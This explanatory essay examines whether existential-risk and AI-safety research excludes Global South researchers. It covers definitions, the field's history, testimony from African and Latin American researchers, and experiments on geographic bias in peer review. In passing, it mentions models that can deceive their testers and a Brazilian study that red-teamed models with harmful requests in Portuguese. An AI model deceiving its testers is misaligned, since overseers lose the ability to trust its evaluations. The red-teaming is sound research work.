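# Global South perspectives, universal values and claims of novelty in long-term risk research

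## What do "universal" and "new" mean in this debate?

Researchers in existential risk studies, an academic field formed since about 2000, study events that could kill everyone or ruin civilisation beyond repair, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Such an event would affect all of humanity, but the people who study these risks are a small and fairly uniform group. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, two Cambridge researchers, Sundaram and Mani (2025), report that authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for about 65% of the English-language papers they found on the subject. Critics worry that researchers from elsewhere may go unheard or uncredited, and that those in the field may be treating the values of a few universities as the values of all humanity and presenting as new what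 other people have long known. A common reply is that whether an argument about extinction is sound doesn't depend on who makes it.

Both sides lean on the words "universal" and "new", and people use each word for quite different claims. Separating them takes some vocabulary first.

### The field's basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into academic use. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"). People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least find ways to cope, while a terminal one kills its victims or cripples them for good. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome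 would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

All-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia is a clear example of an existential risk, because it might kill everyone or leave survivors who never rebuild. A smaller exchange between India and Pakistan does not qualify on Bostrom's account, because humanity's potential would outlast it. Under the second half of the definition, a permanent worldwide collapse counts as existential even if millions live through it. Researchers still dispute whose existence and potential the term "existential" should cover.

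A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life or well-being across the world, whether or not humanity survives. For example, harvests could fail on several continents and a billion people could starve before the rest recover. Most researchers treat existential risks as the extreme end of this class. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual meaning as the death of "a significant fraction" of all humans or a comparable loss of well-being, but this leaves open how much is significant. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković once suggested a threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. Many later writers use 10% of the world's population, around 800 million people today, and a few prefer 25%. Sundaram and Mani call the first two figures arbitrary, and the choice of threshold affects which real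 events qualify. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people, or as many as 20 million on higher estimates, which would put it well above the 10 million threshold but far below 10% of humanity.

Longtermism is a moral view, whereas the other two terms name kinds of danger. Longtermists hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. A city council deciding where to bury toxic waste is taking a longtermist view if it gives serious weight to the people who will drink the groundwater in five thousand years. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend the stronger claim that in many situations, the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the long-run future. They argue that even on conservative estimates, far more people may live in the future than are alive now, and that the moral importance of an event does not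 depend on when it happens. Together, these premises imply that the future outweighs the present in a great many decisions.

People can oppose extinction without accepting longtermism, because extinction would kill the eight billion people alive today. But longtermism and concern about extinction have been linked for much of the field's history.

### Three waves

Other researchers in the field tend to cite the history written by two of its members, Beard and Torres (2024). *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* covers the field up to 2020 and divides its history into three "waves", each a bundle of definitions, values and methods.

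They date the first wave from Bostrom's 2002 paper. Its values came from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and from total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. On these values, if the future could hold astronomical numbers of enhanced and happy people, anything that prevents that future is an unprecedented loss. Researchers listed possible causes of disaster one by one, such as an asteroid or a runaway machine intelligence, traced the path from each cause to catastrophe, and looked for a point where they could interrupt it.

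The second wave grew with effective altruism, a movement that took shape after 2009 around the question of how to do the most good with limited money and time. Effective altruists ranked causes by how important, neglected and tractable they were, and many concluded that shaping the far future ranked highest. They had no prior commitment to transhumanism, and they brought a lot of money, along with new institutes and many new researchers. Longtermism is this wave's characteristic ethic.

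The third wave brought in people from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. They focused less on single causes than on why societies break down after a shock. Disaster researchers separate the hazard (such as a huge volcanic eruption) from the vulnerability (a food system that cannot cope) and the exposure that connects the two (less sunlight reaching crops everywhere). On this approach, a fairly modest shock could cause a catastrophe if the society it struck was fragile enough. The third wave has no agreed moral theory, and some of its members openly reject the aim of maximising future value.

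Beard and Torres caution that the waves are not separate camps, that none of them replaced the one before, and that many people have moved between them without noticing any great change of mind. The borders are loose enough that Sundaram and Mani, describing the same scheme, put Bostrom's work in the second wave. Beard and Torres also place themselves "squarely" in the third wave, which may affect how they describe the limits of the other two. The division is still useful here because the complaint that the field rests on one peculiar picture of the good life fits the first wave far better than the third.

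### Southern, Western, Anglophone

"Global South" usually means Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. These countries share a position in the world economy, and most have a colonial past. In *The Global South*, Dados and Connell describe the phrase as a shift in focus from development or cultural difference to power relations between regions.

Use of the term "Global South" has grown faster than agreement on its meaning. *The 'Global South' in the study of world politics* (2021) found one publication that used it in a title, abstract or keyword in 1994, 30 in 2005 and more than 1,600 in 2020. Most recent articles seem to leave it undefined. Some scholars mean poor countries. Others mean a diplomatic alliance, and usually use the Group of 77, a United Nations negotiating bloc that now has 134 members, as a proxy. A third group means resistance to dominant economic and political power, so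 the South can be anywhere, including a poor district of a rich city. The idea has a European precursor in the work of Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist who wrote about northern Italy's domination of the south.

So the Global South has no single view of human extinction. China and India have gained influence in world affairs that most countries in sub-Saharan Africa have not, and people within any one of these countries disagree about religion, technology and what we owe people not yet born as much as people in the United States do. A researcher from Lagos therefore can't speak for the Global South as a whole. The category can still point to places whose scholars a field may have failed to read.

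"Western" and "Anglophone" also mean different things, though critics of the field often treat them as the same. Anglophone work is written in English and circulates among institutions that work in English, which leaves out a good deal of Western writing. In 1805 the French author Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville published *Le Dernier Homme* ("The Last Man"), a novel in which humanity dwindles through infertility. Mary Shelley's English novel with the same title appeared in 1826. Beard and Torres mention both, but a reader who knew only Shelley's because they couldn't read French would have missed a Western source. Anglophone work can also come from outside the West. A philosopher in Delhi or Nairobi who publishes in English is part of the Anglophone literature, at least nominally.

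Language also affects how researchers measure the field. Jehn and colleagues built their survey by searching for two English phrases, "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", and they acknowledge that the literature relevant to those risks is much larger. This is a reasonable way to study people who use the terms, but it cannot measure how much has been written about the end of humanity under other names.

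### Three claims inside "universal"

Someone who says that "preventing human extinction is a universal value" may only mean that the value applies to everyone. Extinction would kill every person on earth, so every person has a stake in avoiding it. This is universality of scope, and it is all Bostrom claims when he writes that in an existential risk "humankind as a whole is imperiled". A writer can make this kind of claim without consulting any of the people it covers.

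The speaker may instead mean that people everywhere hold the value. This is universality of acceptance, which researchers can investigate through surveys, interviews and reading many traditions. Beard and Torres write that few people share the first wave's transhumanism or total utilitarianism, and that most of the public and most academics would probably find it absurd if the field's aim were to bring some 10<sup>46</sup> future people into existence.

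In the most ambitious sense, a value is universal if people can justify it from any reasonable starting point, so that a Catholic, a Confucian and a utilitarian could each reach it from premises they already hold. Beard and Torres come close to this when they say that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing human extinction, or even allowing it, though most treat it as a less serious wrong than traditional utilitarianism does. If "mainstream" means mainstream in English-speaking philosophy departments, the claim is much narrower than it looks, and someone would have to work through other traditions one at a time to broaden it.

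None of these claims guarantees the others. Abolitionists held that slavery was wrong for everybody at a time when many societies practised it, so their claim was universal in scope but not in acceptance. If every society on earth agreed that women were inferior, the belief would still have no justification. In arguments about long-term risk, the usual mistake is to slide from scope to acceptance, as when a researcher writes about all of humanity and ends up implying that all of humanity agrees. Critics make a different mistake when they show that many people reject a value and conclude that no one could justify it to them.

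### Three claims inside "new"

An idea is new to the world if nobody had it before. It is new to a literature if the people writing in that literature had not come across it, even if people elsewhere had. It is new as a formulation if someone has made an old idea precise, perhaps with a definition or mathematics.

In an invented example, an economist in London argues that a region should spread its grain over many small stores, so that no single flood, fire or army can take all of it. She names the principle and derives the best number of stores for a given level of danger. Her referees have not seen the idea before. Then a historian finds an eighteenth-century village record in Tamil that forbids keeping more than a third of the harvest under one roof, for the same reason. The idea was new only to the journals that she and her referees read. She was not the first to propose it, though she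 may well be the first to model it. She took nothing from anyone if she had never heard of the record, but she could not say that if she had read it and left it out. All of this would be equally true if the record were in German.

Researchers in the field make several kinds of claims about novelty, and some are much easier to defend than others. When Bostrom calls existential risks "a recent phenomenon", he means that, apart from comets and asteroids, there were probably no significant ones before the middle of the twentieth century. An old manuscript could not refute that, because the claim is about dangers such as bombs rather than ideas. His surprise at "how little systematic work" existed is a claim about a literature, and it depends on which literatures he had looked at. His grid and definition are formulations, and Jehn and colleagues credit him with introducing the term. Beard and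 Torres make a much stronger claim when they write that "the very idea of human extinction is a recent invention". They are claiming that the idea was new to the world, which one clear earlier statement in any language would refute.

### What an idea's origin can show

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. People on both sides of this debate may be tempted to make it, for example by rejecting a theory of the far future because it took shape at Oxford, or accepting a principle of stewardship because it comes from a colonised people. The same reasoning would count against the term "Global South", which owes a debt to an Italian writing about Italy. Beard and Torres avoid the mistake. They say that the unpopularity of the first wave's values does not necessarily undermine the truth of its claims, but does limit which risks those researchers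 look into and whom they can work with.

Origin becomes legitimate evidence here because it can show which alternatives nobody examined. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists ways in which humanity might end suddenly, roughly in order of how likely he thought them. The first five are deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we live, badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered virus. He set aside supervolcanoes, loss of biodiversity and the build-up of air pollution as too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. He offered the order only as a starting point for discussion. Bostrom's immersion in transhumanism is a good reason to re-examine what he set aside, though it does not show that his ranking is wrong.

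Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher whose work Beard and Torres discuss, argued that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to one discipline, and had neglected slow, messy ones such as soil erosion and freshwater scarcity. Researchers also reconsidered volcanoes. Sundaram and Mani cite an estimate, co-authored by Mani, that the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century may be as high as 1 in 6. They contrast it with the 1 in 10,000 given by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. This comparison overstates the disagreement, because Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, and an eruption can threaten civilisation without causing one. Even so, a very low published estimate may lead funders to overlook a hazard that deserves some of their money.

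Neither correction depended on the critics coming from the Global South. Mani works at Cambridge, and in both cases the earlier list lacked contributions from people with other training and interests. An alternative may therefore be missing because of researchers' disciplines more than their country or language, and a critic who blames the field's Anglophone character has to show that it kept the alternative out. Researchers' backgrounds also affect how much weight their agreement deserves. Fifty researchers who studied under the same few people and read the same forty papers do not hold fifty independent opinions, which lowers confidence in their consensus. But the critic still has to name the neglected idea, and that idea has to survive the same scrutiny as the ideas already accepted.

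## What do researchers outside wealthy Western institutions report?

A few researchers have described how, in their view, the field's Anglophone character kept them or their ideas out. Their accounts are good evidence of what they experienced but much weaker evidence of anyone's motives, since researchers rarely learn the real reason a proposal failed.

Very little testimony comes from existential risk studies itself. The closest accounts are about half a dozen essays and forum posts, mostly on AI safety (research into preventing serious harm from AI systems) or the effective altruism community. Several of the writers are organisers or policy specialists rather than academics, and none writes from Asia. More accounts probably exist in Portuguese, Chinese or Hindi, and people who gave up on the field early have little reason to describe the experience on its forums. There are too few cases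 to tell how common the treatment is. Researchers in political philosophy, peace studies and AI ethics have described similar experiences at greater length. Their accounts are useful for comparison but are not about extinction research.

### Ignored or judged off-topic

Anthonio Oladimeji runs AI safety courses in Nigeria and builds language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin English. In *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, he writes that when he tells people about his work, the most common reaction is a polite pause, which he takes to mean "that's interesting, but is that really AI safety?" He is interpreting a silence, so this may reflect his own expectations as much as his listeners' views.

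He gives two main reasons why the work does belong. First, developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and most of those people, like most of the training text, are Western. In his own work, he keeps finding that what a system has learned about mental distress is wrong for West Africa. Second, he argues that AI could cause a catastrophe by gradually weakening human oversight in countries with weak regulators, and that almost nobody in AI safety studies this. A fair-minded listener might consider the first point a matter of product quality, but the second is plainly about catastrophic risk and is harder to dismiss as off-topic.

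Liz Orembo, who works for the policy institute Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, thinks the boundary of the AI safety agenda is in the wrong place. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) separates model risks, such as a system that can deceive its testers or help someone build a weapon, from deployment risks, which depend on where people use the system. She accepts that model risks deserve attention, but argues that a model can pass every safety test and still do harm in a country where nobody tested it in the local language and nobody can appeal against its decisions. Her examples include credit-scoring systems that shut informal workers out of finance and translation software that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

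Orembo calls these deployment risks "existential", but they don't meet Bostrom's definition, and a researcher who leaves them out of a paper on human extinction may just be staying on topic. Her complaint is stronger when aimed at AI safety, because that term could cover far more than extinction and a small group of countries has largely decided what it covers.

Others complain more of being absent from the debate than of being rejected. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), researchers and practitioners from Africa write that global debates have not "meaningfully integrated" African perspectives. Arthur Kouadio, a programme manager in Abidjan who is new to effective altruism, makes a similar point in *What three years of program delivery in West Africa taught*. He calls the absence a "structural blind spot" and does not think anyone intended it. He thinks who takes part matters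 less than who sets the agenda and decides what counts as rigorous evidence.

Some work that appears to be missing exists but is not widely known. When a reader pointed Oladimeji, an AI safety organiser in Nigeria, to several African groups already working on AI safety, he replied that more was going on than an outsider would think, and that the wider community could not see it. One of the centres was new to him too, so Northern ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

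Researchers can also find that their topic is seen as marginal in their own region. According to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey by a Brazilian who once managed a research programme at the Oxford Internet Institute, the mainstream debate there is about bias, jobs, surveillance and dependence on foreign technology, and people still argue over whether existential risk belongs in it. Someone in São Paulo who studies how humans might lose control of advanced AI may have to justify the topic to people around her before she has to justify being based in Brazil to anyone in California.

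Sevilla (2022), in *A digression about area-specific work in LatAm*, reports that people repeatedly discouraged two Spanish-speaking organisers in the effective altruism community from doing research in their own areas of expertise. A grantmaker suggested that they translate key effective altruist texts instead, although they had no expertise in translation and the community already had a translation project. Their grant request then went on hold. Others urged them to move to the movement's main hubs to gain legitimacy, while people with no experience of Latin America were encouraged to start projects there.

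Jaime Sevilla is well placed to hear such stories. *The Spanish-Speaking Effective Altruism community is awesome* lists him as director of the research group Epoch and a co-founder of a Spanish-language group on global catastrophic risks. But he reports other people's experiences without naming them. He also calls the episodes isolated and says miscommunication and differences in judgement probably explain them better. A commenter in Uganda agreed that the movement undervalues local knowledge. He added that funders turn down good people all the time and that he could not judge this case without knowing what the two had applied for.

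### Cited late, invited for show, used for data

The fullest account of the remaining complaints comes from Macarena Marey, a political philosopher. *Welcome Macarena Marey!* (Bertram, 2022) introduced her on the academic blog Crooked Timber as a researcher at Argentina's national research council and a lecturer in Buenos Aires. In *my experience with geopolitics of knowledge in political philosophy so far*, Marey (2024) wrote that philosophers like her count at best as "providers of particular cases and data", and that Europeans and English speakers then use the cases to build theories they call universal.

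Marey says that when she cites authors from outside the leading countries, reviewers "almost always" ask her to add a famous Northern author who said something similar decades later. She adds the reference because the journal will not publish the paper otherwise. Reviewers also ask her to explain the Argentine background because readers do not know much about it, and she wonders why professional researchers can't look up Argentina's last dictatorship. Asking for background may be reasonable in a journal with readers everywhere, but it is unfair if the same journal never asks an American to explain the New Deal.

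Marey also receives many invitations to give talks and write chapters, and has suspected every time that the hosts wanted her for appearances. She acknowledges that her "inferiority complex" may be distorting her view.

She draws the boundary around the English-speaking world plus France, Germany and Italy, and insists that language is not the main problem. Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher at Utrecht, replied under the post that language matters a great deal because it marks an author as an outsider, and that the prestige of one's university and doctoral supervisor also matters. Robeyns had earlier gone through the *Oxford Handbook of Political Philosophy*. Utrecht University's *The vicious cycle of ignorance and exclusion in philosophy needs to be broken* reports that philosophers working in the United States wrote 20 of the handbook's 23 chapters and philosophers then working in Britain wrote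 the other three, so none came from France, Germany or Italy. In that book, at least, the divide was between Anglophone countries and all others, including the Netherlands and Argentina.

In other disciplines, the complaint about data is a suspicion that few people have tested. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) raises the possibility that Southern partners supply data and access to communities while Northern partners keep control of publication and credit. It offers no evidence for this, because most of its participants were from the North, even though 15 of the 38 projects were in the South. In peace studies, Njeri, Maschietto and Bueno (2026), in *Unsettling epistemic hierarchies in peace and conflict studies*, cite an analysis of 4,318 journal articles in which authors in high-income countries wrote 76% of the articles about low-income ones. That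 share is consistent with Northern researchers using the South as a source of data, but also with their having more money and time to write. It does not show whether they credited local colleagues.

### The "Lost in Translation" interviews

A more systematic set of accounts comes from AI ethics, though it concerns the values that should govern AI systems and does not mention human extinction. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) looked for people who knew both AI and a particular culture well. They identified 62, of whom 17 agreed to take part and 14 completed an interview. The participants came from Bangladesh, France, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, the United States and Zambia, so the sample is international but not purely Southern.

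Each video interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The interviewers listed five terms common in AI ethics guidelines (bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy) and asked participants to define each one "based on your cultural context". They then asked about the risks and benefits of AI and how people should govern it. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts, grouped the labels and looked for common themes.

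The participants did not reject the five values, but many understood the words differently from the guidelines. Some described privacy as belonging to a family or community as a whole, and one complained that privacy laws recognise only the individual. Transparency meant being able to question a decision and trace where it came from. One participant described farmers who became uneasy about sharing their data because nobody could explain how a system predicted rain. Fairness depended largely on access, since a service doesn't help people who can't reach it, however evenly it treats its users. Oguine and colleagues call the difference between the intended and local meanings a "translation gap".

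They also warn of "participatory extraction". A company might consult a community at length and use what it learns to improve a global product, without giving the community any say over it. Marey's complaint about data is similar, except that here the people supplying the knowledge have formally taken part.

The study has clear limits as evidence about cultures. Interviewers asked participants to define privacy based on their cultural context, which makes it awkward to reply that culture has nothing to do with it. Many parents in Ohio might also say that privacy belongs to the family, but the study had no comparison group to test this. One remark about how "we" speak in Māori culture carries the code of a participant listed under Bangladesh, so readers can't safely match quotations to countries. Oguine and colleagues acknowledge that the findings do not generalise and that their participants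 do not represent whole cultures. The interviews do show that people can all endorse "fairness" in a guideline and still want different things from it. The interviewers did not ask about "humanity's potential", so the study can't show whether the same is true of that phrase.

### The knowledge trap

Sarah Njeri is from Kenya, and Roberta Holanda Maschietto and Natália Bueno are from Brazil. In March 2025 they held a three-day workshop in Meru, Kenya, to train early career researchers from the Global South in academic publishing and grant writing. Looking back on it, Njeri and colleagues describe a "knowledge trap", in which scholars who want to challenge the academic hierarchy first need recognition from the institutions at the top of it.

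Suppose a researcher in Nairobi thinks that leading journals undervalue detailed studies of a single place. To reach their editors, she has to publish in those journals, which means writing in English, using the theories their reviewers prefer and drawing general lessons from her local study. Few people hear her complaint unless the journals accept her work, but her success then looks like proof that the system is open.

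The three readily admit that they are in the trap themselves. All have doctorates from European institutions, two now work in Europe, and the British Academy paid for the workshop. Their article did appear in a journal from the National Autonomous University of Honduras, though in English.

Marey says that Latin American philosophers often avoid citing one another because they believe editors are more likely to reject a paper unread if it cites "too many" works in Spanish. Researchers could easily check this by comparing the reference lists of papers that the same philosophers published in Spanish-language and English-language journals on similar subjects. Marey decided at one point to stop seeking recognition from people who ignore her work, and then wrote about the decision on an English-language blog.

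### Testimonial injustice, appropriation and extraversion

Philosophers have named several of these harms, and each definition determines what must be shown to prove one. Miranda Fricker defines "testimonial injustice" as giving a speaker less credence than she deserves because of prejudice about who she is. A doctor who doubts a patient because of her accent commits this injustice, but doubting her because somebody mixed up the files is an honest mistake and does not count.

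The two Spanish-speaking organisers suffered testimonial injustice if the grantmaker trusted their judgement less because they worked in Latin America. To confirm this, we would need to know what the same grantmaker told people in London or Boston with similar qualifications and plans. If those people were also told to translate books, the region was not the reason for the advice. Sevilla suspected that the grantmaker overvalued general community-building, which would be a disputable view about strategy rather than prejudice.

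Epistemic appropriation, a term from the philosopher Emmalon Davis, covers two wrongs. Others may take up an idea while its originators lose the credit, or they may use it in ways that benefit them and harm the originators. Marey's experience with reviewers comes closest to the first. But she names neither the earlier authors nor the later ones, and a famous philosopher who repeats an old point from Lima may never have come across the original. A strong case would need the dates of both texts, some sign that the later author knew the earlier work, and citations that went to the wrong person.

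None of the accounts from AI safety or effective altruism describes a stolen idea. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* comes closest, though its Brazilian author does not accuse anyone. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and co-authors argued that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state by small steps as AI makes their participation unnecessary, which they called "gradual disempowerment". The Brazilian author sees the same structure in what Latin Americans have long said about economic dependency and the loss of sovereign decision-making. So far this is only a resemblance, but it would be worth finding out whether the newer argument drew on the older one.

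Paulin Hountondji, a philosopher from Benin, used "extraversion" to mean that scholarship in the South takes its questions from the North and addresses its answers to Northern readers. AI safety in Latin America shows some signs of this. According to the same Brazilian survey, American funders linked to effective altruism pay for nearly all of the work, with roughly $800,000 coming from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. National science councils have no identifiable budget for it. Most training programmes feed people into institutions abroad, and local universities are wary of looking like branches of someone else's project.

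But people can adopt a foreign question because they think it is a good one. The Brazilian author borrows an idea from the modernists of the 1920s, who used the term *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, for absorbing a foreign influence and making something of your own from it. A group at the Federal University of Goiás took the Northern method of attacking a model with harmful requests and applied it in Portuguese as well as English. They found that whether a model refuses can depend on which minority the request targets, which matters both in Brazil and to the companies that build the models. To confirm extraversion, we would need to know what these researchers chose to study when the money came from Brazil without conditions, and whether they wrote it up for different readers.

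### Origin or unorthodox views?

Two researchers at the centre of the field have also described a hostile reception. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge, published a paper criticising existential risk research for lacking a rigorous and safe methodology. Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, writes that they "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over it. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected them to be sceptical. Some reviewers engaged generously. Others accused the pair of bad intentions, and several people, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Cremer's impression, which she did not measure, was that the best predictor of a negative review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism.

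Cremer did not know whether the fear of funders was justified. In the replies, the philosopher William MacAskill said it pained him to hear of the pressure and offered to help find money for critical work. Another commenter wrote that whoever had given the warning did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and the head of EA Funds, a grantmaking body, said it was interested in funding critiques. Another reader called the paper poorly argued and far too broad, and asked what "tried to prevent" had meant in practice and whether any threat to funding was real. No one in the exchange identified a funder who had punished anyone. Researchers who expect punishment may still keep quiet, and Cremer says many people thanked her privately for saying what they would not dare to write.

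So working at prestigious institutions in their own countries did not protect these critics. The field's founding ideas also met resistance. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed AI alignment as "very fringe", even though prominent people at Oxford and Berkeley were working on it. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Academics evidently dismiss ideas they find strange, wherever those ideas come from. In a *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, researchers who met at a workshop in May 2023 acknowledged that the field did not yet have the diversity of methods and perspectives it needed, which is a problem for dissenters in Cambridge as well as Nairobi.

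Cremer and Kemp's trouble differs from Oladimeji's, however. More than 20 people read their drafts, and some of the movement's most influential members replied in the thread, while Oladimeji describes a polite pause. Unorthodox views explain why people fight over a paper better than they explain why people ignore one. But a new writer without a famous paper gets little attention anywhere, including in Oxford.

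One way to separate the two explanations is to look at people from outside the centre who do conventional work. If origin is the problem, they should struggle too. The few available cases conflict. Sevilla's two organisers apparently wanted to work on established causes and were still discouraged, which suggests that location mattered. Members of an AI safety group in Buenos Aires work on standard technical problems, publish through workshops and sometimes write with established researchers abroad. The Brazilian survey reports that they lack money, computing power and a permanent laboratory, but not that anyone dismisses their work. That fits better with a field that accepts outsiders as long as they work on its usual questions.

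The two explanations can also combine. Someone who lives with weak regulators and untested translation software is more likely to think those things belong in AI safety. Reviewers could then reject every paper on such subjects without any prejudice about nationality, and Southern researchers would still have their papers rejected more often. Orembo's question about who decides what counts as a safety problem would apply to those reviewers, though Fricker's term would not.

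Cost may also explain some exclusion. A South African who had lived in Boston for about seven years argues in *An elephant in the community building room* that bringing people from South Africa or India to conferences in Britain or America often costs about four times as much as a local attendee's travel, with no clear sign that they are more skilled. The writer feels guilty that the money spent on their own career could have gone to a Boston graduate instead. They concede that they have little empirical evidence for this view and may be underestimating the value of diversity. One commenter replied that a privileged and uniform group with real power is likely to have blind spots, which a comparison of travel costs would miss. But the South African's main complaint was that the big funders had probably already chosen between a worldwide movement and a narrow, influential one, and had never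 told applicants.

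## Does a researcher's country or language affect how work is received?

Knowing who writes the field's literature helps in finding out how often people discount work because of where it comes from. For their 2025 review, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic publications, found 3,437 documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and selected 1,105 for review. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed around 60% of the publications, close to the 65% that Sundaram and Mani report. Germany, Australia and Canada also had a substantial share, and only a few authors worked outside the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

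The group is narrower than those figures suggest. About three-quarters of the authors are men, including all ten of the most prolific. Many of the most prolific authors work or have worked at one of four small organisations, one of which, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has closed.

Jehn and colleagues grouped the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite many of the same sources. A paper on nuclear winter and a paper on volcanic eruptions would count as similar if both cited the same crop modelling studies, even if neither cited the other.

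A search for two English phrases leaves out some work, and the grouping created a second gap. Roughly half of the documents had no real connection to the main group, mostly because they shared few references with the rest. An author in Dhaka who wrote about global catastrophe and cited mainly Bengali scholarship could easily have landed in that half. Jehn and colleagues went through the unconnected documents by hand and discussed the relevant ones, but the author counts probably describe people who cite the field's usual sources better than they describe everyone who uses its terms.

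The search also missed plenty of work from rich countries. Jehn and colleagues name the University of Helsinki's research on global food shocks, most of the literature on nuclear winter, and one of Jehn's own papers, on growing seaweed after a nuclear war. So a work's absence from the count is not evidence that anyone excluded it because of its origin.

The 60% figure can't show bias either. A field might have few authors in Nigeria because few people there applied for its grants, because Nigerian universities had no posts in the subject, or because reviewers marked down work from Nigeria. To test for bias among reviewers, a study has to give them the same work and change only where it seems to come from.

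### The same abstract from a different country

Researchers have tested this in medicine and several other disciplines, though rarely. In *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, Skopec, Issa and colleagues (2020) screened more than 3,000 titles and found only three randomised experiments that met their criteria. The most direct was by Matthew Harris, a co-author of the review.

Harris and his colleagues asked clinicians in England to rate four published abstracts on tuberculosis treatment, HIV services, a cholesterol drug and methadone. A month later, the clinicians rated the same abstracts with different sources. An abstract first attributed to Harvard or Freiburg was now attributed to Addis Ababa in Ethiopia or Mzuzu in Malawi, or the other way round. Smith (2017), in *Strong evidence of bias against research from low income countries*, adds that the clinicians thought they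 were taking part in a speed-reading survey, and that only three noticed the switch. Of the 551 who rated the first set, 347 also completed the second. Because each of these 347 rated both versions, the comparison isn't affected by some people marking more harshly than others.

The clinicians rated an abstract 4.5 points more relevant on a scale of 0 to 100 when it seemed to come from a rich country, and rated their likelihood of recommending it to a colleague 3.1 points higher. The difference for strength of evidence was 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 2.8. Smith, a former editor of *The BMJ*, puts the first two gaps at "around 25%", which does not match these figures.

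The clinicians may have had a fair reason for the largest gap. A doctor in Leeds who sees that a paper comes from Malawi might assume that the patients were Malawian and the hospital short of equipment, and conclude that the results matter less for her own practice. She could make that guess about the setting without having a low opinion of the researchers. The rating for strength of evidence is closer to what Fricker means by testimonial injustice, because it concerns whether to believe the researchers, but the effect on that rating was small and may not exist. Harris and his colleagues had another explanation, which was that well-known criteria for judging evidence leave less room for unconscious bias.

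An earlier experiment by the same group gave a weaker result. They asked 899 professors at American schools of public health to rate four abstracts. Switching the source to a high-income country made the professors more likely to recommend one abstract, but the results for the other three were inconclusive.

*Measuring the bias against low-income country research* used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words. Smith reports that 321 health professionals and researchers took it. Four-fifths at least slightly associated rich countries such as Canada and Japan with good research, and poor ones such as Malawi and Bangladesh with bad research. When asked directly, 58% disagreed that poor countries were as likely as rich ones to produce good research. Some of them may have been prejudiced, and others may have been thinking of poor countries' smaller laboratory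 budgets. The answers did not correlate with the test scores, so it is unclear what either would predict about how someone reviews a paper.

In the largest experiment, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021, *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*) found that an author's location had almost no effect on ratings of abstracts. They asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract from their own discipline. Within each discipline, the text was the same, but the authors appeared to work at a high-status American university, a lower-status American university or a lower-status university in another country. Participants scored the abstract for originality, credibility, significance and clarity, for a total of 4 to 20 points. Across all six disciplines, any plausible effect of the author's location was smaller than 0.3 points.

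Nielsen and colleagues also asked whether participants would open the full paper and whether they would accept it for a selective conference. They made 36 comparisons and found two statistically significant differences, about as many as chance would produce. Contrary to their expectations, political scientists were less willing to accept an abstract from a high-status American university. Public health researchers were less willing to open a paper from a lower-status university outside the United States than from one inside it. The second difference may well be due to chance, though it resembles what Harris found among clinicians.

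All of these participants knew that their answers would not affect any real decisions. A few studies have looked at real decisions by comparing reviewers who could see authors' names with reviewers who could not. Nielsen and colleagues describe one such study of 13,000 abstracts submitted to the American Heart Association between 2000 and 2004. American abstracts did relatively better when reviewers could see who had written them, and so did abstracts from highly prestigious American institutions.

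At a computer science conference in 2017, each of 500 papers had four reviewers, only two of whom knew the authors' names. Knowing that a paper came from the United States made no clear difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Knowing that it came from a top university multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.58, which would raise an even chance to about 61%.

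Skopec and colleagues describe an older experiment that also concerned institutions more than countries. Peters and Ceci took 12 published papers, replaced the authors' affiliations with fictional or unknown ones, and resubmitted them to the journals that had published them. Only one was accepted. Peer review is erratic enough that some of the others would probably have been rejected with their original affiliations too.

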